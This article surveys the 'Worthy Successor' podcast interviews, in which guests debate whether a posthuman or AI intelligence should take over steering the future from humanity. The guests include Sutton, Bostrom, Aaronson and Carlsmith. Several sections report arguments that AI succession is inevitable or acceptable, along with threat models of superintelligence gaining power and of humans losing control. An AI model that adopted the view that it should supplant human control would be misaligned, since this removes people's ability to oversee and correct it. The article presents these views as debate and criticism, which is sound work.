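# The "Worthy Successor" interviews on The Trajectory podcast: what the guests said

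## What is the "Worthy Successor" series, and what does it ask its guests?

"Worthy Successor" is a series of long interviews on The Trajectory, Daniel Faggella's podcast about what intelligence might become after humans. Since July 2024 he has asked scientists, philosophers and company founders what kind of posthuman intelligence would deserve to steer the future. A posthuman intelligence here means a mind, made or evolved, with abilities far beyond those of present humans. By early October 2026 the series had reached its 34th numbered episode.

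Faggella founded Emerj, a market-research firm that covers artificial intelligence. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, John Koetsier said Faggella had interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders. Faggella launched The Trajectory on 7 March 2024 with a five-minute introduction in which he promised "realpolitik" on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. He set three questions for the show: who the power players in AGI are and what drives them, what posthuman future people are moving towards or should be, and what to do about it.

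### The thesis

The series takes its name from Faggella's essay "A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI". He uses the term for an intelligence so capable and valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. The word "gladly" is important because succession, the passing of control from humans to another kind of intelligence, could also happen by force, or because people stopped paying attention while machines took over more and more decisions, and neither would give anyone a reason to welcome the successor.

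Most work on the safety of advanced AI aims instead at alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what humans intend or value. An aligned AI is good because of what it does for people, whereas Faggella's successor has to be good in its own right, roughly as people take a human life to be good apart from its usefulness to anyone else. Someone might pursue both aims, wanting alignment first so that a later handoff (a succession that humans choose deliberately) goes to something they have reason to trust. But a perfectly obedient machine with no inner life would be aligned without being a worthy successor.

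Faggella asks for two traits in particular. One is sentience, the capacity to have experiences, including pleasure and suffering. The other is autopoiesis, a word biologists coined for the way a living cell keeps producing and repairing itself. He extends it to a mind, or a whole civilisation of minds, that keeps developing new powers and new kinds of value. He also uses *potentia*, a term from the philosopher Spinoza, for all the powers by which a living thing keeps itself going. One of his essays is titled "Potentia – The Morally Worthy 'Stuff'".

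Taking away each trait in turn makes it easier to see why Faggella wants both. Suppose machines spread across the galaxy and do brilliant mathematics but feel nothing. If value depends on experience, they add no value to the galaxy. Now suppose instead that the future belongs to minds that are permanently content but have stopped learning or changing. They have plenty of experience, but it will never become richer, and the first shock they are not equipped for could end it. Faggella also argues in his essay "Negative Utilitarianism Won't Take Us Where We Need to Go" that reducing suffering is not enough.

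Faggella compares humanity to a torch and the living process to its flame. Humanity carries the flame for a while, as other species did earlier, and he cares more that it keeps burning and grows than about who carries it. The image has become more prominent over time. In 2026 he began a companion series on *The Trajectory*, "Stewarding the Flame", about what "flame" life has that non-life lacks. His description of one of its interviews mentions keeping humans relevant as the "torch" of the living process. He also offers guests two possible roles for humans, "steward of the flame" and "ward of the cosmos". The first suggests that people still take part in what happens next, and the second that something greater looks after them.

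The thesis rests on at least two premises that a guest can reject. The first is that whatever makes human life matter could also exist in other beings, and in larger amounts. Someone who cares about particular people, their descendants and their way of life may agree that humans are a passing stage of evolution and still see no reason to prefer a grander replacement. The second premise is that humans could recognise a worthy successor if they built it. They could test its capability fairly easily, but not its sentience, because a system that has learned from human writing can talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any. Testing whether it would keep growing endlessly would also take a very long time.

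Faggella holds that a worthy successor is the right purpose for AGI. This does not imply that every AI that overtakes humans is worthy, that a worthy successor exists now, or that companies should hurry to build one. His conversation on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, covered whether humanity should "eventually" create AGI, which leaves the timing largely open. The successor also need not be a pure machine. Faggella's standing description of his show lists "man-machine merger" alongside AGI as a route beyond humanity. In a merger, humans and machines would combine rather than one replacing the other.

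In *AI After Us*, an interview held on 7 January 2026 for his Nonzero podcast, Robert Wright discussed with Faggella whether Faggella is a "successionist", someone who believes that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over. The label fits Faggella's long-run goal, but his definition of a worthy successor is conditional, and a person could accept all of it while opposing every current AI project. The two also discussed succession scenarios to avoid, how successionism compares with accelerationism (the view that AI development should go as fast as it can), and how the heads of AI companies rationalise their race to AGI. Faggella also runs invitation-only symposia on the theme, and his thesis has attracted published criticism.

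### Goals and methods: the three-by-three matrix

Before the series began, Faggella had a tool for sorting such views, a nine-cell grid called the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. One axis shows the future a person wants as intelligent systems become more powerful, and the other shows the methods that person would use to get there. The hosts of the podcast London Futurists, who heard him present it at the Beneficial General Intelligence summit in Panama City in 2024, liked it because the usual debate between "accelerationists" and "doomers" conflates the two, as though everyone who hopes for posthuman minds must want them quickly and everyone who wants to slow down must want humans in charge forever.

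Someone may hope that minds far beyond the human will one day inherit the future, and also want governments to agree on strict limits until people understand what they are building. On the matrix, that person is at the posthuman end for goals and the restrictive end for methods, though they are neither an accelerationist nor a doomer in the ordinary sense. People in the opposite corner want AI to remain a tool for human purposes and think that open competition, with little regulation, is the best way to keep it one.

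Faggella used the matrix in much of the podcast's first series, "AGI Destinations", five interviews that ran from March to June 2024. Two of the titles illustrate the matrix's two axes. "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor", with the AI researcher Dileep George, is about the goal. "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good", with Ben Goertzel, who leads the AI company SingularityNET, is about the method. A person's view on one question does not tell you his view on the other. This matters for the "Worthy Successor" guests because their answers mostly concern the goal.

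### How the series grew

"Worthy Successor" began on 26 July 2024 with an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. At first Faggella described the series in the words he had used for "AGI Destinations", as a look at preferable and non-preferable futures. He linked to the matrix but not to the essay on worthy successors for the Bostrom interview, then replaced the matrix with the essay for the second interview, with Richard Sutton. By the fourth, with Scott Aaronson in September 2024, he had settled on his current description: the series explores "the kinds of posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

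That is a much more pointed question, and it rests on the assumption that some posthuman intelligences do deserve it. A guest who thinks that none would, or that "deserve" means nothing at such a scale, has to dispute that assumption before answering.

Faggella billed Joscha Bach's episode of 25 October 2024 as the "sixth and final installment" of "Worthy Successor" and turned to a series on how to govern AGI. He brought "Worthy Successor" back on 14 March 2025 with the biologist Michael Levin, calling the episode an "additional installment", and used the same phrase for Richard Ngo's in April. According to one directory's episode list for The Trajectory, new instalments came out roughly once a month through the spring and summer of 2025, between episodes of other series.

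"Worthy Successor" interviews became a larger share of The Trajectory in the autumn. Between 31 October 2025 and 22 May 2026, Faggella released seventeen of them and, according to another directory's list, only one other episode. The interviews also grew longer. Bostrom's lasted 38 minutes, Bach's two hours, and the January 2026 interview with the futures theorist John Smart three hours and 46 minutes. The evidence for what the guests think is therefore uneven, because some had time to qualify an answer and come back to it. Bostrom, probably the best-known guest, had the least time of these three.

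The table covers the series up to 6 October 2026, when David Pearce's interview was the latest. Two entries are less certain than the rest. Episode 31, with Henry Shevlin, came out sometime between Benjamin Bratton's on 22 May 2026 and David Dalrymple's on 14 August. Episode 32 came out in the same period and is probably the interview with the Columbia engineer Hod Lipson.

| No. | Guest | Field | Date |
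|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | 26 July 2024 |
| 2 | Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning | 9 August 2024 |
| 3 | Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience, long-term futures | 23 August 2024 |
| 4 | Scott Aaronson | Theoretical computer science | 13 September 2024 |
| 5 | Jeff Hawkins | Brain theory and AI | 11 October 2024 |
| 6 | Joscha Bach | Cognitive science, AI | 25 October 2024 |
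| 7 | Michael Levin | Developmental biology | 14 March 2025 |
| 8 | Richard Ngo | AGI research | 25 April 2025 |
| 9 | Kristian Rönn | Technology entrepreneur, author | 23 May 2025 |
| 10 | Peter Singer | Moral philosophy | 20 June 2025 |
| 11 | Emmett Shear | Technology entrepreneur | 18 July 2025 |
| 12 | Martin Rees | Cosmology, astrophysics | 1 August 2025 |
| 13 | Ed Boyden | Neuroscience | 22 August 2025 |
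| 14 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas | AI research | 31 October 2025 |
| 15 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosophy, AI alignment | 14 November 2025 |
| 16 | Robin Hanson | Economics | 28 November 2025 |
| 17 | Michael Johnson | Consciousness research | 12 December 2025 |
| 18 | David Sloan Wilson | Evolutionary biology | 26 December 2025 |
| 19 | Brian Thomas Swimme | Cosmology, philosophy of science | 9 January 2026 |
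| 20 | Susan Schneider | Philosophy of mind | 23 January 2026 |
| 21 | John Smart | Futures studies | 30 January 2026 |
| 22 | Stephen Wolfram | Computation and complexity | 13 February 2026 |
| 23 | Francis Heylighen | Evolution and complexity | 27 February 2026 |
| 24 | Weaver Weinbaum | Philosophy of intelligence | 6 March 2026 |
| 25 | Luciano Floridi | Digital ethics | 13 March 2026 |
| 26 | Ben Goertzel | AGI research | 20 March 2026 |
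| 27 | Lee Spector | Evolutionary computation | 17 April 2026 |
| 28 | Vincent C. Müller | Ethics of AI | 24 April 2026 |
| 29 | Terrence Deacon | Cognitive science, anthropology | 8 May 2026 |
| 30 | Benjamin Bratton | Philosophy of technology | 22 May 2026 |
| 31 | Henry Shevlin | Philosophy of cognitive science | Between 22 May and 14 August 2026 |
| 32 | Hod Lipson (probably) | Engineering | Between 22 May and 14 August 2026 |
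| 33 | David Dalrymple ("Davidad") | Mathematically verifiable AI safety | 14 August 2026 |
| 34 | David Pearce | Philosophy | 25 September 2026 |

The podcast's other series are "AGI Destinations", "AGI Governance", "AI Safety Connect", "US-China AGI Relations", "Early Experience of AGI" and "Stewarding the Flame".

Of the first six guests, only Bostrom came from outside computing and brain science. Later guest lists lean much more towards philosophy and evolutionary theory, and the conversations have also shifted, from what sort of machine to build towards whether life has a direction that a machine could continue. Faggella found at least one of the podcast's guests, the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng, through an earlier guest, the investor Jaan Tallinn. Introducing Zeng in another series, Faggella said he had asked Tallinn who on the United Nations' advisory body on AI had good ideas about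 AGI, and Tallinn named Zeng at once. Some guests have been in more than one series, including Goertzel, who had already appeared in "AGI Destinations", and Levin, who returned to open "Stewarding the Flame".

Faggella, who has a declared thesis, invited people he found interesting, and they were interested enough in his question to spend an hour or two on it. The number of guests who favour succession is therefore very weak evidence of what AI researchers or philosophers in general believe. The episode titles also need some care, because Faggella wrote them. He called the Martin Rees episode "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", which reduces 77 minutes of conversation to one line and makes stepping aside conditional on "they" being conscious.

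## Which guests would accept machines taking over, and on what conditions?

Thirteen of the guests come closest to accepting a succession, but they want different things from the successor. Some care most about whether it would feel anything. Others want it to preserve knowledge, keep adapting or last a very long time. Richard Sutton sets hardly any requirements for the successor and cares more about how the change happens. For almost all of them, the evidence of what they told Faggella is the title and description he wrote for the episode, so this section takes their reasoning mainly from what they have said and written elsewhere.

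### Guests who put experience first

Faggella titled his interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. He describes Rees as seeing humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and an era in which artificial minds design their own successors, and as minding the loss of our species less than wasting the chance of a far more varied and powerful future. Faggella's description does not mention consciousness, but Rees discusses it in his book *On the Future* (2018). He wrote that a future of zombies (beings that behave intelligently and feel nothing) would look bleak, but that we would have no reason to resent the dominance of conscious machines.

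Requiring the machines to be conscious is less demanding than it sounds. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, argued that we would have no more reason to call sufficiently capable robots zombies than to call other people zombies. He also thought that experts largely agree machines will overtake us but disagree about how fast. If capable behaviour is good enough evidence of consciousness, every machine able to take over would meet the requirement.

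The title of Peter Singer's episode refers to joy and the exploration of the good, and the emphasis on joy fits his philosophy. Since *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer has argued that a being's species carries no moral weight in itself. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering. On this view, a machine's joy matters as much as the same joy in a person, but a machine that feels nothing has no moral weight of its own, however intelligent it is.

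Under Singer's theory, a succession can be acceptable, but a joyful successor isn't enough to make it so. The people and animals alive at the time also have interests, and their suffering during the changeover is subtracted from the total. The "exploration" half of the title may mean that a successor should keep finding out what is worth wanting instead of locking in today's best theory, though this is a guess based on a few of Faggella's words.

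Kristian Rönn, a technology entrepreneur, wrote *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), a book about how competition rewards whatever spreads, even when it harms everyone. For example, a fishing fleet that holds back loses to one that doesn't, and then both run out of fish. In the interview's title, Faggella describes Rönn as wanting a blissful successor beyond Darwinian competition. The idea is attractive because animals feel pain only because it helped their ancestors survive, and a designed mind need not inherit it.

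Rönn's successor would need protection from competition, because any less blissful AIs that copied themselves faster would end up with the resources. That seems to require binding agreements among all the powerful minds, or one mind strong enough to enforce the peace. These two mechanisms are an inference, and Rönn may have another in mind.

The case for counting Michael Johnson among the guests who accept succession is weak, because his best-known proposal is about what makes experience good, not who should run the future. Faggella quotes him as working on "how to turn consciousness into a real science". His 2016 book-length essay, *Principia Qualia*, proposes that each experience has an exact mathematical structure and that the symmetry of this structure determines how pleasant the experience is. The proposal is speculative, but if it is right, two machines could behave identically and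 differ completely in worth, because only one has the right structure in whatever physical process produces experience.

### Sutton's case for succession

Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. When Faggella interviewed him he was also a research scientist at Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AGI company. Faggella called the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024). In September 2025 Sutton set out his reasoning on succession to another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, as an argument in four steps:

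1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence (intelligence well beyond any human's).
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Humans merging with AI would therefore satisfy his argument just as well as AI replacing them.

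Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps, but he should have challenged the fourth more. Very intelligent people often work for less intelligent ones, because laws, ownership and armies also decide who has power. Sutton's argument requires the gap in intelligence to grow so wide, or so much time to pass, that none of these arrangements hold. The first step is true today, but rival states have agreed limits on nuclear weapons without a world government or much other agreement. A slower or more selective succession looks compatible with everything Sutton said.

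Proving that succession is inevitable would not make the successor worthy, and Sutton told Patel that the possible outcomes include bad ones. He is optimistic for other reasons. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building intelligence would be a triumph of that effort. He also sees a turning point in the history of the universe, in which dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, an undated talk at a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton asks people to meet this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

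The cosmic story depends on a distinction between replication and design. Sutton calls living things replicators because they can be copied without anyone understanding them, as when parents produce a child without knowing how a brain works. A designer who understands a mind can change it deliberately and much faster, and designed AIs could then design further AIs. But today's large neural networks fit his description of replicators rather well, because companies can copy them perfectly and still cannot explain most of what goes on inside them. If the new age is special because designers understand the minds they make, it has not arrived yet, and AI could take over before it does.

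Sutton thinks humans can choose whether to regard such machines as offspring, and be proud of them, or as strangers, though he finds it curious that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. Patel replied that kinship doesn't settle much about whether to hand over power. The Nazis were human, he said, but anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would still worry about giving them power.

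Sutton makes the claim that humanity never had control most clearly when he talks about ordinary citizens. He told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. He thinks the present situation is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who likes things as they are. Patel replied that, at the time of the Russian Revolution, a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change was being offered before supporting it.

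Patel's answer is right, and Sutton's argument has another gap. My having very little control does not show that humanity would lose little. The people who control the bombs need others to work and fight for them, they need food and clean air, and they die. This has limited what even the worst rulers could do or wanted to do. A superintelligence might have none of these limits.

### Decentralised cooperation, and Shapira's objections

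Sutton thinks the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should seek decentralised cooperation and avoid central control driven by fear. In the Patel interview, he reasons that people want different futures. Anyone who insists that the whole future must go their way is being "kind of aggressive", and several people insisting on different futures will end up in conflict. He thinks it is better to work on one's own goals and family, which are far easier to control than the universe.

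The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports on a University of Toronto session with Sutton and the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who is also one of Faggella's guests. One question at the session was whether AI agents could become something like citizens instead of remaining tools forever. A citizen has its own goals but lives under the same rules as everyone else. Citizenship is probably the friendliest way to picture Sutton's proposal, since it does not require humans to surrender to anything.

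Some of Sutton's remarks on digital minds help explain why he expects many of them rather than one. A mind with spare computing power could make itself smarter, or it could send a copy of itself to study something far away and report back. Patel had imagined huge numbers of copies reporting to a central master. Sutton thinks this will be harder than it looks, because what a copy brings back might contain viruses or hidden goals, and a mind that absorbed it might no longer be itself. Minds would then have a reason to keep some distance from one another, which favours decentralisation, though Sutton does not draw this inference himself. The same risk is worrying for cooperation, because if an AI cannot safely trust its own returning copy, humans cannot safely trust either of them.

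Patel suggested treating AIs somewhat as good parents treat their children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to take part in harm, but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, and said parents manage anyway. Sutton accepted teaching general principles but added the condition that change should be voluntary, not forced on people.

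This is the closest he comes to saying what would make a succession acceptable, but it fits badly with the rest of his argument. If succession will happen whatever people want, their consent cannot decide whether it happens. It might decide smaller things, such as whether a particular person accepts augmentation or whether a town lets AI run its courts, though refusing could bring serious disadvantages once everyone else has agreed. And according to the first step of Sutton's argument, nobody can speak for humanity, so nobody could consent on its behalf.

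Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and thinks AI will probably drive humans extinct, responded to Faggella's interview with Richard Sutton within four days. In his 86-minute commentary, *Richard Sutton Dismisses AI Extinction Fears with Simplistic Arguments* (2024), he looks for the main disagreement between Sutton and people who expect catastrophe. He criticizes Sutton's view that AI is the next step in human evolution and a force for progress, not a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons.

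In a debate with an audience in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira reduced his general case to three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, we will not align the first ones, and even with aligned ones "the equilibrium is lethal". An equilibrium is a state in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. He was not talking about Sutton that day, but the second and third claims are also objections to relying on decentralised cooperation. People usually trade because they would lose more than they gained by robbing each other. A misaligned superintelligence that could take everything would not have that reason to trade. Even if every AI faithfully served its owner, rivalry between the owners could leave ordinary humans with nothing to live on.

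Sutton and Shapira both expect that nobody will be in charge, that superintelligence will arrive, and that it will gain power. They disagree about whether this can go well without anyone directing it, and Shapira has the stronger argument. Human cooperation has worked best among rough equals, and Sutton's own fourth step implies that humans and AIs will not stay rough equals for long. But Shapira's three claims do not answer Sutton's other worry, that a central authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AI would itself be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

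### Knowledge, long games and adaptation

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the brain-research company Numenta, wants human knowledge to survive. Faggella titled Hawkins's episode *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*. Hawkins had already pointed out in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that if civilisation destroyed itself, everything it had learned would be lost. Fridman, in *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, highlights Hawkins's proposal to store that knowledge so that it long outlives us. Thomas Dewey, on a Siemens blog, quotes a talk in which Hawkins went further. He said that knowledge is what makes humans unique, so the reason to build intelligent systems is to pass it on to machines, which could spread it around the universe.

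Hawkins clearly wants something to outlast humans, but it is less clear that he wants anything to replace them. Someone could send a complete library into orbit as insurance and still want humans to govern themselves for as long as they exist. The talk that Dewey quotes suggests an heir rather than an archive, since machines that carry knowledge across the universe would presumably use it and add to it, but it doesn't include a call for humans to hand over while they are still around.

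There is even less evidence of Joscha Bach's view. The description of The Trajectory's *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* (2024) calls him a cognitive scientist and AI strategist but does not explain the "games". One natural reading comes from game theory, where a long horizon can lead selfish players to cooperate. Suppose two players meet repeatedly. Each earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperator earns 5 that round. After one betrayal, the victim never cooperates again. Let δ (delta) be how much a player values the next round compared with this one, from 0 to 1. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating when δ is at least one half, so players who are patient enough can keep cooperating.

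On this reading, a mind that plans over millions of years has strong reasons to behave well, though Bach is not on record as making this argument to Faggella. But those reasons depend on the victim being able to retaliate. Once humans could no longer punish or reward a superintelligence, it would have no such reason to treat them well, however patient it was.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, mainly gives a warning in his episode. Faggella writes in *A Successor Must be Adaptive* that Hanson thinks humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust, and that without a radical change of course, the present world order will probably collapse and something more adaptive will replace it. Hanson explains why in his essays on "cultural drift". When the world held many small, poor cultures, war and famine weeded out the ones with harmful customs.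 Today's cultures are fewer and richer, rarely die, and change fast, so harmful customs can pile up. He often uses falling birth rates as his example.

Faggella's description does not say that the successor is a machine, and Hanson has suggested in his essays that the heirs might be insular, fertile religious communities such as the Amish. Predicting a replacement is also different from welcoming one. On this evidence, Hanson does not belong with the guests who would hand over to machines, although he discusses such a world without alarm in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy of software copies of human brains. Rönn wants a successor that has escaped Darwinian competition, whereas Hanson would expect anything that escaped it to start decaying.

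### Would an unconscious civilisation do?

We can only infer what Rees, Hawkins and Hanson would each think of the machines in the earlier example, which spread across the galaxy and feel nothing, if those machines also kept all of human science and lasted a billion years.

Judging by *On the Future*, Rees should refuse to let capable machines take over if they aren't conscious. In practice, he might think they were conscious, because he treats capable behaviour as evidence of consciousness. Hawkins would probably accept them as heirs, since humanity's knowledge would survive and be used. He might also reject the premise that they aren't conscious, since he argues in *A Thousand Brains* that machines working on the same principles as the brain would be conscious.

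Hanson would want to know whether the machines can still change, which the description leaves out. A civilisation might last a billion years because nothing has tested it yet, and a perfect library can last without adapting at all. If these machines do keep adapting, they meet the requirement in his title, whether or not they are conscious. That doesn't mean he would be glad of the result, since an adaptive successor could be one that nobody would choose.

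### Succession as a stage of evolution

The remaining five guests treat a successor as part of a much longer story, though the evidence for this is mostly Faggella's episode titles. Ben Goertzel's episode is "The Primordial Soup of AGI Minds", which suggests a mixture of early AGIs from which later minds evolve, much as life arose from chemistry. The episode with John Smart, who directs the EvoDevo Institute, is "Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence", which suggests a single line of development with humans somewhere in the middle. Lee Spector works on evolutionary computation, where programs improve through repeated random variation and selection, so for him evolution already happens inside machines. The cosmologist Brian Swimme's title is "Life Is Bigger Than Humanity", and one can agree with that without wanting a machine in charge. Evolution also produces parasites, so a later stage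 isn't necessarily a better one.

Francis Heylighen, a theorist of complex systems in Brussels, doesn't seem to belong among these guests. Faggella called Heylighen's episode "The Self-Organizing Universe After Humans", but elsewhere Heylighen describes a future that still has people in it. In *Why AI Optimism and Our Values can Synergize with Francis Heylighen*, Delio quotes him on a coming "global brain", a thinking system that arises when technology links everyone on the planet. Humans would be parts of that system, so they would not have to step aside for it.

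## Which guests want humans to remain part of the future?

Humans would live on as part of Heylighen's global brain, but that doesn't mean they would run it. People who want humans in the future can mean any of three things. They may want humans to survive alongside greater minds. They may want human values to continue in a changed form, perhaps in beings who aren't human. Or they may want humans to keep the final say.

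Mountain gorillas survive only where people leave them enough forest. If everyone moved into software and kept friendship, music and law going there, human values would continue without any biological humans. People have to survive to stay in control, but they could be in charge of powerful machines and still lose the values they started with.

Most of the "Worthy Successor" guests who want humans to remain part of the future argue for human survival or for continuity of values. Faggella heard the firmest defences of human control in his other series.

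### Bostrom and the price of leaving room

In *AGI That Saves Room for Us*, Faggella introduces Nick Bostrom as the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute but does not summarise his argument. The title suggests that humans would survive, and Bostrom's writings explain why that might take few resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined people agreeing to turn almost all of the reachable universe into matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, while keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still be used this way, so even someone who cares only about total pleasure would lose almost nothing.

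Carl Shulman and Bostrom put numbers on a similar bargain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Some digital minds might get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources, in which case giving them everything would produce the most total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom considered giving them 99.99% and humans 0.01%. That split would be about 99.99% as good for total well-being as giving the digital minds everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If output grew a millionfold, the human share would be a hundred times everything the world produces today.

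The bargain requires little sacrifice from an AI only once that wealth exists. At the start, nearly all the resources that an AI can reach are on Earth, and leaving humans enough of them could mean giving up a lot. Somebody also has to make the later, richer minds keep the promise. Faggella's list of works for the episode includes *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favour AIs that put their own interests first.

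In the future Bostrom describes, humans would not need to be in charge, or even useful. In *Deep Utopia*, published four months before the interview came out, he asks what would give people's lives a purpose once machines could do everything better. So he makes a good case for human survival, and for human values continuing inside the reserve, but non-humans could hold the power that protects it.

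### Aaronson and the Golden Rule

Scott Aaronson's position is much better documented, because he described the interview on his blog and then argued about it with readers, including Faggella. Faggella's *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them* portrays Aaronson as wanting AI to inherit and develop human values, but Aaronson defends a slightly different position in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*.

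Faggella repeatedly told Aaronson that an AGI's morality would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours is to a sea snail, and that we need to make peace with this. Aaronson answered that some moral rules may be universal. Every thriving civilisation might accept the Golden Rule (treat others as you would want them to treat you), just as every one would agree that 5 is a prime number. An AGI could then arrive at the rule without inheriting it from anyone. If instead our descendants' morality will be utterly alien, Aaronson finds it hard to have any preferences about their future, which gives him no reason to resist or support a succession by such beings.

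In the comments, Faggella wrote that the Golden Rule is probably a mammalian habit that far greater minds won't share, though he hopes Aaronson is right. Aaronson doesn't claim to know, but he thinks that moral truths, if there are any, are like arithmetic in that they don't depend on observation. He argued that if placing two objects beside two others always made five, we should conclude that physics produces an extra object, not that 2 + 2 = 5. By the same reasoning, a reader's example of animals that routinely kill the young of others would not refute the Golden Rule.

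Even a universal Golden Rule might not protect humans, which is a bigger problem for Aaronson than Faggella's objection. Many people accept the rule and still eat snails, because they don't count snails among the "others". Aaronson was discussing which beings can act morally, rather than which deserve protection, when he said he had trouble seeing sea snails as moral agents. He suspects that some of morality does extend to mammals that care for their young and can support or betray allies. An AGI could set its standard for moral agency or for protection just too high for humans to meet.

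Aaronson has a separate reason to value the people who exist now. He rejects "meat chauvinism", the idea that only flesh and blood matters, but thinks humans may be special because nobody can copy, predict or rewind us. He imagines learning that a loved one is now a robot, picked from a warehouse of a thousand identical copies, and that someone then shoots a few of the copies and offers to print more. He takes it as obvious that his moral attitude to the copies would differ from his attitude to the person he had thought irreplaceable.

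Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied that amnesia already rewinds people to some extent without making them less special, and that being able to erase someone's memories does not make it right. She has the stronger argument about how to treat a copy. But destroying the only one of something is a greater loss than destroying one of a thousand, so if a succession killed people, a successor with backups could not restore what was lost.

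None of this is a defence of permanent human control. Aaronson wants the rival camps in AI safety to get along, and he and Faggella discussed regulation at the end of the interview. Aaronson told one reader that people who had thought it through could oppose SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models, but shouldn't dismiss the whole subject as hysteria.

### Carlsmith's wiser civilisation

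Joe Carlsmith was a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and spoke to Faggella in a personal capacity. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Faggella writes that Carlsmith treats AI as a set of tools that might help people become clearer thinkers and better philosophers. In this view, the successor would be a wiser version of our own civilisation rather than a single entity that replaced it.

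Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024) suggests a reason for this preference. People who fear AI often argue that a powerful mind with slightly wrong values would push those values to an extreme and leave a world that humans find worthless. Carlsmith points out that the argument applies to humans too. Any two people's values differ a little, and they might diverge just as far if both people had enough power and time to reflect. The value of keeping humans in control therefore depends largely on which humans they are. He is drawn to norms such as tolerance and respect for boundaries, which let people with different values share a civilisation without depending on a single ruler, human or machine, to get the values exactly right.

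Of Faggella's guests, Carlsmith comes closest to defending human survival, continuity of values and human control together. It is less clear whether he wants humans to keep control forever, since a wiser civilisation might decide to hand it over.

Carlsmith's proposal also depends on distinguishing tools that improve people's judgement from tools that replace it. A parliament might ask an AI for advice and at first check its reasoning carefully. Twenty years later, nobody can follow the reasoning, but the members always vote for the advice because it has always worked. A succession has then happened, even though the members still hold formal power. Carlsmith could fairly answer that the tools were meant to make people think more clearly, and these members don't. But a government under pressure from its rivals may care more about getting good advice quickly than about understanding it.

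### Humans as parts of a larger living thing

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Emmett Shear and David Sloan Wilson all draw on biology, where separate living things often combine into larger ones. The evidence for their views comes only from Faggella's interview titles and short descriptions.

Faggella called Agüera y Arcas's episode "AGI Symbiosis and the Arrow of Intelligence". In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas argues that life became more complex largely through mergers, in which organisms came to depend on one another and to reproduce together. He thinks humans and their technology already have such a relationship. In the standard biological example, a bacterium began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago, and its descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy. Mitochondria are now enormously numerous, but human mitochondria have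 only 37 genes left and cannot live on their own. Humans could similarly survive in a symbiosis with AGI without controlling anything.

Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch, was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive and runs the AI company Softmax. In *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, Faggella describes Shear's vision of AGI as a new kind of cell joining the tissue of intelligent life. No cell in a body gives orders to all the others, so the image suggests that humans and AGI would coexist without humans in control. They also discussed what humans might owe digital minds, and the trade-off between safety and stagnation. Shear has said elsewhere that steering an AI would be a form of slavery if the AI is a being and not a tool.

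Cells have a reason to cooperate that AIs lack. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so a skin cell that dies for the body still helps its genes spread. Bodies also kill many cells that stop cooperating, and cancer can develop when they fail to. Shear's tissue would need something to give humans and AGI a shared interest, and some way to stop those that don't cooperate.

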